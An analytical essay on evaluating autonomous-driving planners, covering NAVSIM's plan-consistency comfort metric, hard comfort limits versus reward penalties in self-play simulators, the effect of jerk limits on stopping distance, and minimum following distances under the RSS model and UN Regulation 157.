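Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 10 m/s and its planner alternates between slowing for a junction and driving on. One plan brakes at 1 m/s² for four seconds. Half a second later, the next plan accelerates at 1 m/s², and the one after that brakes again. Each plan stays within the comfort limits. Each also passes the history comfort check, because NAVSIM joins it to the human driver's steady motion rather than to the planner's previous plan.

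If the car follows each plan until the next one arrives, its acceleration swings by 2 m/s² every half second. If each swing takes 0.2 seconds, the jerk before smoothing is 10 m/s³, more than twice nuPlan's longitudinal limit. These swings cannot affect PDMS because it scores each plan separately.

The inconsistency between plans comes mainly from what the planner learned rather than from random variation. Many of these planners start from random noise and refine it into a trajectory, so two plans could differ by chance. But when Fu and colleagues gave one RL-trained planner the same starting noise in every scene, its extended comfort rose by only 0.19 points. Averaging four plans raised it by 0.50 points.

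The abrupt drops in PDMS may lead planners to change their paths from one plan to the next. In one scene, six plans from DriveBase+ ended within 46 cm of each other, but two scored about 87 and four scored zero for leaving the drivable area. Training on this score strongly rewards a small shift in path that avoids a zero, but doesn't reward keeping to the path planned half a second earlier.

Extended comfort measures the ride only indirectly, though, because the recorded car follows the human's driving between the two frames rather than the first plan. A baseline that always plans to hold its current speed and heading failed the test in about 40% of first-stage scenes on navhard, even though its plans could differ only because the human driver had changed speed or direction between frames. Planners trained with RL often cover more ground than the human did, so some of their measured inconsistency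 may come from the mismatch between their plans and the human's driving.

The overlap also includes parts of a plan that the car may never carry out. If the car replans every half second, a difference between plans for three seconds from now may disappear before it affects the passengers. A fall from 86 to 27 is a good reason to suspect a rougher ride, but measuring how much rougher requires a closed-loop test.

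### Adding consistency to the reward

Fu and colleagues suggest adding extended comfort to the reward as a next step. This would probably raise the extended-comfort score, since RL improved the parts of driving that its reward measured. It is also practical, because training could hold the previous plan fixed and score each new plan against it.

RL can raise EPDMS while keeping plans almost as consistent. In *CAR-VLA* (2026), RL raised EPDMS from 88.5 to 90.3, while extended comfort slipped only from 86.0 to 85.8. With one partial version of the reward, progress rose from 86.3 to 93.5 and extended comfort fell only to 84.7, but collisions and departures from the drivable area increased and EPDMS fell by 1.3 points. These results do not isolate the effect of rewarding extended comfort, which would require two training runs that differ only in that term.

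Another possible safeguard is to keep a planner close to the version trained on human driving, but a weak constraint may not be enough. Fu and colleagues trained ReCogDrive with a term that favored imitation, and extended comfort still collapsed.

A planner could also satisfy the new term by ignoring new information, which is the easiest way to keep its plans consistent. On navhard, a planner that received only the car's own motion and its navigation instruction, with no view of the road, passed extended comfort in nearly 80% of scenes. That was among the best results, but its EPDMS was 14.1. The collision term would stop RL from going that far, because a crash reduces the score to zero, while an inconsistent plan reduces it by at most an eighth. But extended comfort still penalizes a planner that rightly changes its plan when a pedestrian steps out, and the human filter does not remove the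 penalty.

A good extended comfort score also doesn't guarantee comfort in a closed loop. Wang, Xiang and colleagues' planner, WA-JEPA, scored 88.1 for extended comfort on navtest, while DrivoR scored only 70.2 and 44.7 in the two stages of navhard. Yet in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that generates realistic camera images, WA-JEPA's comfort score was 0.66 and DrivoR's was 0.94. The NAVSIM figures come from different test sets, and WA-JEPA may have faced more situations that required hard braking because it completed more of its routes. Even so, measuring the consistency of plans on recorded scenes seems a poor substitute for measuring the vehicle's motion.

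Adding extended comfort to the reward is still worthwhile, because a planner that keeps reversing its decisions is hard to justify. But EPDMS would still omit the speed limit and the time gap to the car ahead, so a planner trained with RL could learn to speed or follow closely instead. Extended comfort also stops being an independent check once developers train on it. They would need to keep some measures out of training, preferably jerk and following distance from a closed-loop test. They could also put hard limits on the car's motion, so that the planner cannot trade comfort for a higher reward.

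## Comfort limits built into the planner's choices

Rothenhäusler et al. built hard limits on motion into the simulator where they trained policies (learned planners that choose one action at each time step). The limits removed nearly all the harsh motion, but even the looser set more than tripled the collision rate. Whether that increase is a real drawback depends on how the policies without limits had avoided collisions.

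### Escapes no real car could make

The policies drove in PufferDrive, a simulator in which a policy chooses one of seven accelerations and one of 13 steering commands every 0.1 seconds. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the default range of accelerations as −4 to 4 m/s². The previous choice doesn't limit the next one, so a car can go from full braking to full throttle in a single step. The resulting jerk is 80 m/s³, about 19 times nuPlan's longitudinal limit. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses the same range and says its bounds reflect real driving, which is fair for individual accelerations but not for jumps between them.

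Rothenhäusler et al. rewarded their reinforcement learning policies only for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A policy that heads for a parked van and swerves at the last moment therefore scores as well as one that slows down early, and the near miss does not raise the collision rate. Without comfort limits, the policies moved more harshly than aggressive human drivers do on well over a quarter of their steps. The highest jerk was about 46 times the limit for aggressive driving.

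Sisask and colleagues had a similar problem in the same simulator. Under their early policies, the car took sharp curves at speeds impossible on a real road, until the researchers capped the grip of the tyres.

### The envelope and the collapsing grid

The limits come from *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (Bae, Moon and colleagues, 2020), which describes a driving style by five numbers: the highest forward acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, longitudinal jerk and lateral jerk. Rothenhäusler et al. use two of the paper's profiles. The normal profile is based on what seated passengers accept, about 2 m/s² of acceleration and 0.9 m/s³ of jerk. The aggressive profile is based on the extremes of human driving, including 3.07 m/s² of acceleration and 5.08 m/s² of braking. Neither is gentle, since participants in the Delft simulator would have rated a forward pulse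 of 2 m/s² "very bad".

At every step, the simulator works out which commands would keep the car inside the envelope. If a car is braking at 1 m/s² and the jerk limit is 2 m/s³, its braking a tenth of a second later must lie between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s². The steering range is harder to find because sideways acceleration depends on speed as well as steering. Sideways acceleration is roughly v² tan δ / L, where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the axles.

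Clipping steering commands, the obvious way to enforce a limit on sideways acceleration, works poorly at high speed because the acceleration at a given steering angle grows with the square of the speed. With a limit of 3 m/s² and axles 3 m apart, the wheels can turn about 20° at 5 m/s, but only 1.3° at 20 m/s. Sisask and colleagues let their policies steer at 0, 2, 5, 10, 19, 29 or 38 degrees either way. At 20 m/s, clipping would reduce all six left-hand settings to 1.3° left and all six right-hand settings to 1.3° right. The policy could then go straight or turn as hard as the limit allows, but it couldn't make a smaller correction. Rothenhäusler et al. call this "grid collapse". Their own policies command how fast the steering angle changes instead of the angle itself, but the range of rates they can command also shrinks with speed.

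Their remedy is to spread the whole grid over whatever range is left. In the example, the 13 steering settings would be about 0.2° apart. The simulator tests 17 steering rates, finds the accelerations allowed with each, and keeps the largest rectangle containing only allowed combinations. It then spaces the 7 × 13 actions across that rectangle, with the middle action repeating the previous command where possible. The drawback is that the same action stands for different commands at different moments, so the policy also receives the rectangle's edges and the previous command as inputs.

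### What the limits cost

Rothenhäusler et al. trained on 80,000 recorded traffic scenes and tested on 10,000 others, each lasting 9.1 seconds. They trained every model three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average percentage of vehicles with each outcome. The last column is 100% minus the other three columns, and probably consists mostly of vehicles that ran out of time.

| Limits | Type of control | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | None of these |
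|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Acceleration | 98.74 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| None | Jerk | 97.68 | 1.16 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Aggressive | Jerk, fixed grid | 96.39 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Aggressive | Acceleration, clipped | 96.77 | 1.68 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Aggressive | Acceleration, adaptive | 96.89 | 1.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Normal | Jerk, fixed grid | 92.32 | 2.39 | 1.27 | 4.02 |
| Normal | Acceleration, clipped | 92.51 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 4.15 |
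| Normal | Acceleration, adaptive | 92.73 | 2.27 | 1.15 | 3.85 |

Grid collapse matters less than the theory suggests. The adaptive grid's goal completion is 0.12 to 0.22 points higher than clipping's, but it has more collisions under the normal profile. Its clearest advantage is keeping cars on the road.

Under the aggressive profile, enforcing the envelope lowers goal completion by only 1.85 percentage points, so Rothenhäusler et al. conclude that it "costs little", but nearly all of that loss comes from crashes and road departures. Collisions account for 1.17 points and leaving the road for 0.46. With the envelope enforced, 165 of 10,000 vehicles collide, compared with 48 without it. Results vary between seeds by only a few hundredths of a point, so training luck does not explain the increase.

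Tightening the envelope from aggressive to normal lowers goal completion by another 4.16 points, but about three of those points are vehicles that neither crashed nor left the road. These cars may accelerate too gently to arrive within 9.1 seconds, which is a much smaller problem than a collision. Many of them might reach the goal in a longer test.

Rothenhäusler et al. reply that comparing the limited policies with the unlimited ones would be unfair, because the unlimited ones achieve their results with motion outside the envelope. They add that the aggressive profile still allows a policy all the motion a human driver would use. They are partly right, because no real car could match some of those escapes, so a real car could not have achieved the 0.48% collision rate even without the limits.

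Comfort limits may still raise the collision rate substantially. The fair comparison is with a car that obeys physics but not comfort limits. The closest match in the table is the unlimited policy that controls jerk, because its acceleration stays within fixed bounds and has to build up over time. It collides 1.16% of the time, while the jerk-controlled policy with aggressive limits has a rate about half higher, at 1.79%. The comparison is imperfect because neither model included a real car's brakes and tyres. A real car can also brake harder than 4 m/s², so the unlimited policies could not brake as hard as a real driver can to avoid a collision.

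The results may also depend on the other vehicles in the scene. One policy drove all of them, so no car had to respond to another that braked harder than it could itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that policies trained among copies of themselves did not automatically cope with other kinds of traffic. The problem was worse when the reward included terms such as comfort and lane alignment.

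The limits also did not produce a comfortable ride. A hard limit rules out the harshest motion but gives a policy no incentive to drive more gently than the limit requires. The adaptive policy spent about 74% of its steps at longitudinal accelerations between the normal and aggressive limits. As Rothenhäusler et al. argue, this is evidence that the policy did not become overly cautious, but it also means that passengers would spend most of the trip at accelerations above the normal limit.

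### How a jerk limit lengthens a stop

Some of the extra collisions happen because a car with limited jerk needs more road to stop. If a car at speed v increases its deceleration evenly from zero to a over a time T, then holds it there, its jerk during that time T is a/T.

During the build-up the car covers vT − aT²/6 and loses aT/2 of its speed. From there it needs another (v − aT/2)²/(2a) to stop. Adding the two distances gives

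v²/2a + vT/2 − aT²/24,

as long as the car is still moving when the build-up ends. The first term is the stopping distance with instant braking, and the last is usually tiny. The middle term is the cost of the ramp, and it equals the distance covered in an extra reaction time of T/2.

A car travelling at 20 m/s would stop in 50 m if it reached a deceleration of 4 m/s² instantly. If the deceleration builds up over half a second, a jerk of 8 m/s³, the car needs 55 m. If it builds up over two seconds, a jerk of 2 m/s³, the car needs 69 m. With a stationary car 55 m ahead, a car with the half-second ramp just stops in time, while one with the two-second ramp hits it at 10.7 m/s (39 km/h). At town speeds, the longer ramp increases the stopping distance by a larger proportion. At 10 m/s, the two distances are 15 m and 22 m.

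Limiting jerk also delays a swerve, and the unlimited policies broke the lateral jerk limit more often than any other. A car that could reach a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² instantly would move 1.5 m to the side in 0.87 seconds. If its sideways acceleration builds at 2 m/s³, the same movement takes 1.65 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels 33 m forward in that time instead of 17 m.

A planner can ramp up braking more gradually if it leaves more room. Ramping up over two seconds instead of half a second requires about 0.7 seconds more time gap at 20 m/s. *Efficient Intersection Control for Minimally Guided Vehicles* (2017) shows this trade-off in a simulated junction. Capping jerk at 20 m/s³ delayed braking and made collisions harder to avoid, which reduced the traffic the junction could handle. With suitable margins, such as 9 m and 0.4 seconds, there were still no collisions. A jerk limit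 is therefore hard to judge without knowing the following distance used with it.

### Penalties instead of limits

The main alternative is to allow harsh motion but penalize it in the reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used this method in Gigaflow, an Apple simulator in which policies learned by driving 1.6 billion km among copies of themselves. At each step, a policy loses the same fixed amount for each limit it exceeds: 3 m/s² for longitudinal acceleration, 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration, and 5 m/s³ for jerk.

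Rothenhäusler et al. object that a penalty can make harsh motion rarer but cannot rule it out, because a policy will still move harshly whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty. The planners trained on NAVSIM's score are a warning, since their plans became less consistent when the reward did not penalize inconsistency.

In an emergency, though, a penalty for breaking comfort limits is preferable, provided it is set well. Gigaflow's settings for a cautious driver show how hard that is. The policy loses 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 points for a collision at 10 m/s, and 0.05 points per step for each comfort limit it breaks. Braking from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² takes two seconds, or about seven of the 0.3-second steps used in training. With one step of excessive jerk at the start, the stop loses about 0.4 points. If nothing else in the reward mattered, the policy should brake that hard only when doing so lowers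 the chance of a crash by more than about ten percentage points. It could therefore accept a 9% chance of a crash to avoid a hard stop, which few passengers would.

The policy can usually avoid both by slowing down early, and Gigaflow's results suggest that it does. With the cautious settings, the policy averaged about 3 million simulated km between incidents. On nuPlan it passed the comfort test in 96.4% of scenes, compared with 94.8% for a planner from Dauner and colleagues, and it had slightly fewer at-fault collisions than that planner.

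Gigaflow also has hard limits, which narrows the dispute. The simulator caps braking at 5 m/s² and sideways acceleration at 4 m/s². A policy can choose only −15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ for longitudinal jerk. Only −15 exceeds the penalty threshold of 5 m/s³ in magnitude, so it is in effect a penalized emergency brake. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) keeps the jerk choices and a penalty for harsh motion.

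The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the hard limit should be. *DriveZero* (2026) sets different limits for braking and accelerating. Its policy can reduce acceleration at up to 8 m/s³, but once the car is no longer braking, it can increase acceleration at only 1 m/s³. The 8 m/s³ limit matches the jerk of the half-second ramp above, which stops the car in 55 m. Separate limits seem better than a symmetrical one, because a car rarely needs to speed up abruptly to stay safe.

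Penalties also need a lot of tuning. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) instead uses recorded human driving to guide the policy. With 100 training maps, adding 30 minutes of recordings lowered at-fault collisions in rule-based traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. This is a safety result, and a policy could cause fewer collisions without driving more smoothly.

### Limits that lift in an emergency

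Bae and colleagues treated their limits as soft in the planner, and they say that jerk stays below 2 m/s³ "except emergency braking". A comfort limit also defeats its purpose if it causes a crash. In *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, a simulated collision produced a deceleration of 18.8 m/s² and a jerk of 41 m/s³, far harsher than any of the braking discussed here.

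Some current software lifts its limits in this way. ROS Index's *trajectory planner*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source robotics software, documents a planner that normally brakes at up to 1 m/s² but can use 5 m/s² when comfortable braking would not be enough. From 20 m/s, a vehicle stops in 200 m at the lower limit and 40 m at the higher one. An obstacle first seen at 150 m therefore counts as an emergency, but braking at about 1.3 m/s² would be enough to stop for it, so a planner that jumped straight to 5 m/s² would be needlessly rough.

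The braking model in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) avoids a sudden jump from comfortable to maximum deceleration by raising deceleration gradually between the two as a measure of danger rises from 0 to 1. After a reaction delay, deceleration increases at 12.65 m/s³, so it reaches 4 m/s² in about a third of a second.

Autoware also has two levels, but its upper one is still mild. Autoware Foundation's *autoware obstacle stop planner* lists normal limits of 0.5 m/s² for braking and 0.5 m/s³ for jerk, and outer limits of 2.5 m/s² and 1.5 m/s³. At the outer limits, a stop from the default top speed of 11.1 m/s takes about 34 m. If an obstacle is so close that stopping would require braking beyond a set threshold, a related Autoware module cancels the planned stop. According to its documentation on ROS Index, the module "does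 not assume a strong sudden brake for emergency". Some other part of the car must then do the emergency braking for these close obstacles.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, deliberately separate comfort from safety. Their planner weighs speed, acceleration and motion sickness according to the passenger's preferences, but gives collision risk a fixed weight. A separate safety supervisor then checks the next 1.5 seconds of the plan. If it predicts a conflict or a departure from the road, it disregards those preferences and looks for a constant command that avoids the problem with as little change in speed and heading as possible. If no command avoids the problem, it picks the one that delays it longest.

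The full system had no collisions on a simulated highway, but a 1.5-second warning leaves little time to brake. Braking at 4 m/s² after such a warning prevents a collision only if the closing speed is at most 12 m/s. That is enough for nearly all situations in the simulation, where other vehicles had target speeds of 12 to 21 m/s and the car could not exceed 25 m/s. It would not be enough if the car approached a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s, so the planner itself would have to start braking earlier.

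The supervisor intervened in 1.621% of the frames recorded while the system was learning passengers' preferences. That is about one second in every minute of driving, too often for the interventions to count as emergencies, though many may have been slight. Still, an emergency exception to the comfort limits could permit rough driving by a planner that routinely brakes late, and hard braking can itself injure passengers. Evaluators should count how often a planner lifts its comfort limits and check each time whether gentler braking a few seconds earlier would have been enough.

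## Minimum following distance in the RSS model and the UN lane-keeping rule

A planner that leaves enough room rarely has to brake hard. The usual advice for human drivers is the two-second rule: the front of their car should reach a sign at least two seconds after the rear of the car ahead passes it. This is a time gap, so the minimum distance grows with speed, from 20 m at 10 m/s to 40 m at 20 m/s.

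The two-second rule mainly allows for reaction time. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower needs only the distance it covers before it starts braking. If the leader brakes harder, the follower needs more. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 25 m more to stop than one that brakes at 8 m/s². Covering that distance takes 1.25 of the two seconds, which leaves 0.75 seconds to react. The extra distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 40 m/s (144 km/h) it is 100 m, or 2.5 seconds, and a two-second gap is too short even for a driver who reacts instantly.

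The rule also does not cover a leader that stops instantly, for example by hitting a stationary lorry. A follower braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, but a two-second gap at that speed is only 40 m. The US National Safety Council recommends three seconds instead of two, plus another second for each difficulty, such as rain or fatigue.

### The RSS distance, term by term

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) replaced the fixed two seconds with a calculation. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It expresses common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, as mathematics. They wanted rules they could prove things about because road testing is slow. They estimated that showing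 a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

The RSS distance is the gap a follower needs in one particular worst case. The leader suddenly brakes at a rate B, the hardest braking the model allows for. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond and may be speeding up at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate b until it stops. If the follower starts at speed v and the leader at speed u:

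- During the response time, the follower covers vρ + ½aρ².
- The follower is now travelling at v + aρ, so it needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop.
- The leader covers u²/(2B) before it stops, which gives the follower that much more road.

The minimum distance is therefore

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The table works this out for two cars at 20 m/s, with a cautious and a brisk choice of settings.

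| | Cautious | Brisk |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, ρ | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Acceleration while responding, a | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Follower's braking, b | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Leader's braking, B | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Distance at the starting speed, vρ | 20 m | 10 m |
| Extra distance from speeding up, ½aρ² | 1 m | 0.25 m |
| Follower's braking distance | 60.5 m | 36.75 m |
| Leader's braking distance (subtracted) | 25 m | 25 m |
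| **Minimum distance** | **56.5 m** | **22 m** |
| **Time gap** | **2.8 s** | **1.1 s** |

The same formula can give a distance above or below the two-second rule's 40 m. Starting from the cautious settings, halving only the response time cuts the distance to 40.4 m, and raising only the follower's braking to 6 m/s² cuts it to 36.3 m.

Removing the acceleration term from the cautious settings shortens the minimum following distance by 11.5 m. Only 1 m of that is extra distance the follower covers while it responds. The other 10.5 m comes from having to brake from 22 m/s instead of 20 m/s. A planner that is already following steadily has little reason to accelerate at 2 m/s², so the term mostly adds spare margin.

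The formula also assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. If the brisk follower instead takes half a second to build up to 6 m/s², it needs about 27 m rather than 22 m. If a comfort limit holds its jerk to 2 m/s³, the build-up takes three seconds and the distance rises to about 51 m. A car that uses the brisk distance from RSS and a gentle jerk limit from a comfort study can't stop in time unless it lifts the jerk limit in an emergency.

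The formula can also give too short a distance if the follower is assumed to brake harder than the leader, because its proof requires the follower to brake no harder. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the leader brakes at 4 m/s² and the follower, after accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second, brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum distance of zero because the follower would stop in a shorter distance than the leader. But the gap shrinks by about 1.9 m before the follower slows to the leader's speed, so cars that started bumper to bumper would collide.

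### What the follower must do when the gap is too short

RSS also prescribes a "proper response" when the distance falls below the minimum. During the response time, the follower may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car never reverses or brakes harder than B.

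The RSS proof is sound, but the car ahead can violate its assumptions. A car that hits a lorry decelerates much faster than 8 m/s². To cover every such case, B would have to be infinite, which means treating each car ahead as if it were already stationary. At 20 m/s, the minimum distance would then be 81.5 m with the cautious settings and 47 m with the brisk ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this approach because traffic could not flow normally.

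Following the proper response literally could also make the ride uncomfortable. Braking at 4 m/s² is just under nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s², and 6 m/s² is well over it. The planner can usually avoid both by easing off during the response time, or by keeping a few metres more than the minimum distance so that small changes in the leader's speed do not trigger a response.

### Who chooses the numbers

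Since the four settings determine how cautious RSS is, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set their values. They would allow different values for robotic and human drivers, and for wet or icy roads. Debate should focus on these values, because saying that a car complies with RSS means very little unless they are specified.

IEEE, an engineering standards body, standardised part of the problem in IEEE 2846, published in 2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard's binding content is a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in common driving scenarios. These assumptions concern motion, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. A developer must allow for such braking but still has to choose the limit, for example 6, 8 or 10 m/s². A companion document, IEEE 3321, sets out ways to choose these values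 and to check them by examining what the safety model then does (IEEE, 2024).

The cautious and brisk settings both assume that the leader brakes at 8 m/s², so standardising assumptions about other road users would not distinguish them. The whole difference of 34.5 m comes from the developer's assumptions about its own car's response time and brakes, which the developer can measure. An evaluator should ask for those measurements, including braking on a wet road with worn tyres.

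### The distances in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have fixed actual distances for one kind of system. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The system may operate at up to 130 km/h. Up to 60 km/h, it must keep at least these distances from the vehicle ahead:

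| Speed (km/h) | Cars and vans: time gap (s) | Cars and vans: distance (m) | Buses and lorries: time gap (s) | Buses and lorries: distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 30.6 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 26.7 | 2.4 | 40.0 |

At lower speeds the distance never falls below 2 m for cars and vans, or 2.4 m for heavier vehicles. These values come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes amendments from September 2026 on safety management and on using the system in several countries, but mentions no change to the distances.

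The time gap for cars grows by 0.1 seconds for every 10 km/h, as expected if the follower brakes less hard than the leader. From 10 km/h upwards, the car column almost exactly matches the RSS formula with a response time of 1 second, no acceleration, a leader braking at 8 m/s² and a follower braking at about 5 m/s². The column for buses and lorries matches a response time of 1.2 seconds and braking at 3.7 m/s². The drafters may not have calculated the values this way, though. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from Korea told a UN working group that traffic rules governed the time gaps. At 60 km/h, the UN rule requires 26.7 m for cars, which is between the 43.9 m required under the cautious RSS settings and the 17.2 m required under the brisk ones.

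Above 60 km/h the table no longer applies, and the car must keep the minimum distance required by the country it is driving in. If that minimum were 0.9 seconds, the threshold for fines on German motorways, the required distance would fall from 26.7 m at 60 km/h to about 15 m just above it. Because a car needs more room at higher speeds, an evaluator would do better to extend the table's pattern above 60 km/h than to switch to the threshold for fines.

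Besides setting a minimum distance, the regulation requires the system, at any speed, to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum distance. A car that followed only 0.9 seconds behind would need quick reactions and strong brakes to meet this requirement.

### Cut-ins under the UN rule

For vehicles that cut in, the regulation switches from the time gap to time to collision (TTC). The system must avoid a collision if the TTC, when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, is more than

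closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

The first part allows time to brake away the closing speed at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before braking. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 m. Under the regulation, a collision may be considered unavoidable if the vehicle cuts in closer than this. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

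After a cut-in that does not threaten a collision, the system must restore its following distance at the next opportunity "without any harsh braking". It must also aim not to amplify the leader's speed changes for the traffic behind. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car cuts in 15 m ahead and stays at that same speed. If the automated car brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds and then holds its new speed, it reaches the UN minimum distance for that speed after about 4.7 seconds.

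With the brisk settings, the same cut-in is also dangerous under RSS, but the danger passes much sooner. The planner only has to slow by about 0.6 m/s, which it can do within the half-second response time by braking at about 1.2 m/s². This is enough because the leader's higher speed shortens the minimum distance RSS requires. A fixed time gap does not take the leader's speed into account.

### Adaptive cruise control and the newest UN rules

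Adaptive cruise control has controlled following distance for decades, but with a driver in charge. The 2018 edition of ISO 15622, the international standard for these systems, requires the shortest time gap a driver can select to be at least 0.8 seconds. The system must also offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. At 20 m/s, a gap of 0.8 seconds is 16 m, and a gap of 1.5 to 2.2 seconds is 30 to 44 m.

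An 0.8-second gap is defensible only because the driver can take over. If the system brakes at no more than 3.5 m/s², the lower end of the caps in ISO 22179, it needs 57 m to stop from 20 m/s. A lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s² from the same speed needs 25 m. The 32 m difference is twice the 16 m gap, even if the system responds instantly. A fully automated planner should not use this driver-assistance setting unless the vehicle can also brake harder and respond quickly.

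The newest UN rules for automated driving are less specific than Regulation 157. The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved them in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They include a draft regulation, number 185, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object (United Nations notification, 2026).

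According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters chose to rely more on manufacturers' safety management and safety evidence, and on monitoring on the road, than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Under a proposal for the accompanying guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and manufacturers should explain how they apply this standard, with no single method presumed to be the best.

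The draft regulation also requires systems not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that normal interactions, such as joining from a slip road, are acceptable even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. A manufacturer therefore has to show that its following distance is no shorter than a careful driver would keep and not so long that it holds up traffic unreasonably.

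This flexibility makes sense for systems that drive on many kinds of road, but it makes cars harder to compare. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticised earlier draft European rules for leaving "sufficient space" undefined, since developers could interpret it very differently, and argued for a formal definition. Lane keeping could face the same problem, because GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) reports a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they have approval under the new regulation. Evaluators could still use the old table as a common standard, even for cars that no longer have to meet it.

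### Why headway and TTC disagree

Regulation 157 uses a time gap for steady following because it shows how much time the follower has to react to a surprise. For cut-ins it uses TTC, which shows how soon the vehicles will collide if neither changes speed.

Vogel (2003), in *A comparison of headway and time to collision as safety indicators*, tested whether the difference between headway and time to collision (TTC) matters in real traffic. In six days of measurements around a four-way junction, headway and TTC were independent of each other among cars following another car. Short headways were about equally common at every measuring point, while the share of short TTCs varied from place to place. Vogel recommended headway for enforcement, because a short headway creates the potential for danger, and TTC for judging the safety of a location, because a short TTC means that a dangerous situation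 is happening.

For planners, too, the time gap measures usual following behaviour over hours of uneventful driving, while time to collision (TTC) identifies the moments when something went wrong. Human drivers seem to notice the risk of a short TTC more readily than that of a short time gap. As TTC gets shorter, they look away from the road less often and for less time, but they adapt only modestly to a short time gap.

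A more recent test compared distance headway with TTC on SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings from ordinary drivers' cars. The European Commission presented the results in October 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs summarises them. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The test used the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen crash scores as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance headway had an area of 0.883 and TTC had 0.832.

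Both measures are informative, but the test doesn't show which is better for scoring planners. Cars that are about to crash are close to something almost by definition, so any measure of distance has an advantage. The test also used distance rather than time, and a 10 m gap means something very different in a queue than on a motorway. Most importantly, recognising a crash is easier than predicting which of two planners will crash more often. TRL, a British transport research organisation, recommends in *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* that early-warning measures be collected alongside crash data, but cautions that researchers have yet to establish how such measures relate to risk.

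RSS combines some of the strengths of time gap and TTC, since its minimum distance depends on the speeds of both cars. With the brisk settings, a follower at 20 m/s needs 22 m behind a leader at the same speed, 31 m behind one at 16 m/s and 11 m behind one at 24 m/s. RSS also flags the steady tailgating that nuPlan's TTC cut-off misses: a car 4.5 m behind its leader, with both at 15 m/s, is about 10.5 m short of even the brisk minimum. But RSS needs four assumptions, while an evaluator can compute a time gap or a TTC directly from the recording.

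### Turning a minimum distance into a score

There is no standard way to score a drive against a minimum distance. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics* (2023) lists more than 30 measures for comparing how vehicles behave around a lead vehicle, including RSS, the UN rule, time headway and several versions of TTC. An evaluator has to pick a minimum, then decide how to summarise the moments when the following distance is below it.

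The obvious summary is the share of following time spent below the minimum. It is easy to understand, but ignores how far below the car was. Suppose two planners each follow a leader at 60 km/h for ten minutes, with a UN minimum of 26.7 m:

- Planner A stays 25.7 m behind throughout, so it is in violation 100% of the time, but only by 1 m.
- Planner B keeps 30 m except for six seconds at 8 m, so it is in violation 1% of the time, but by 18.7 m.

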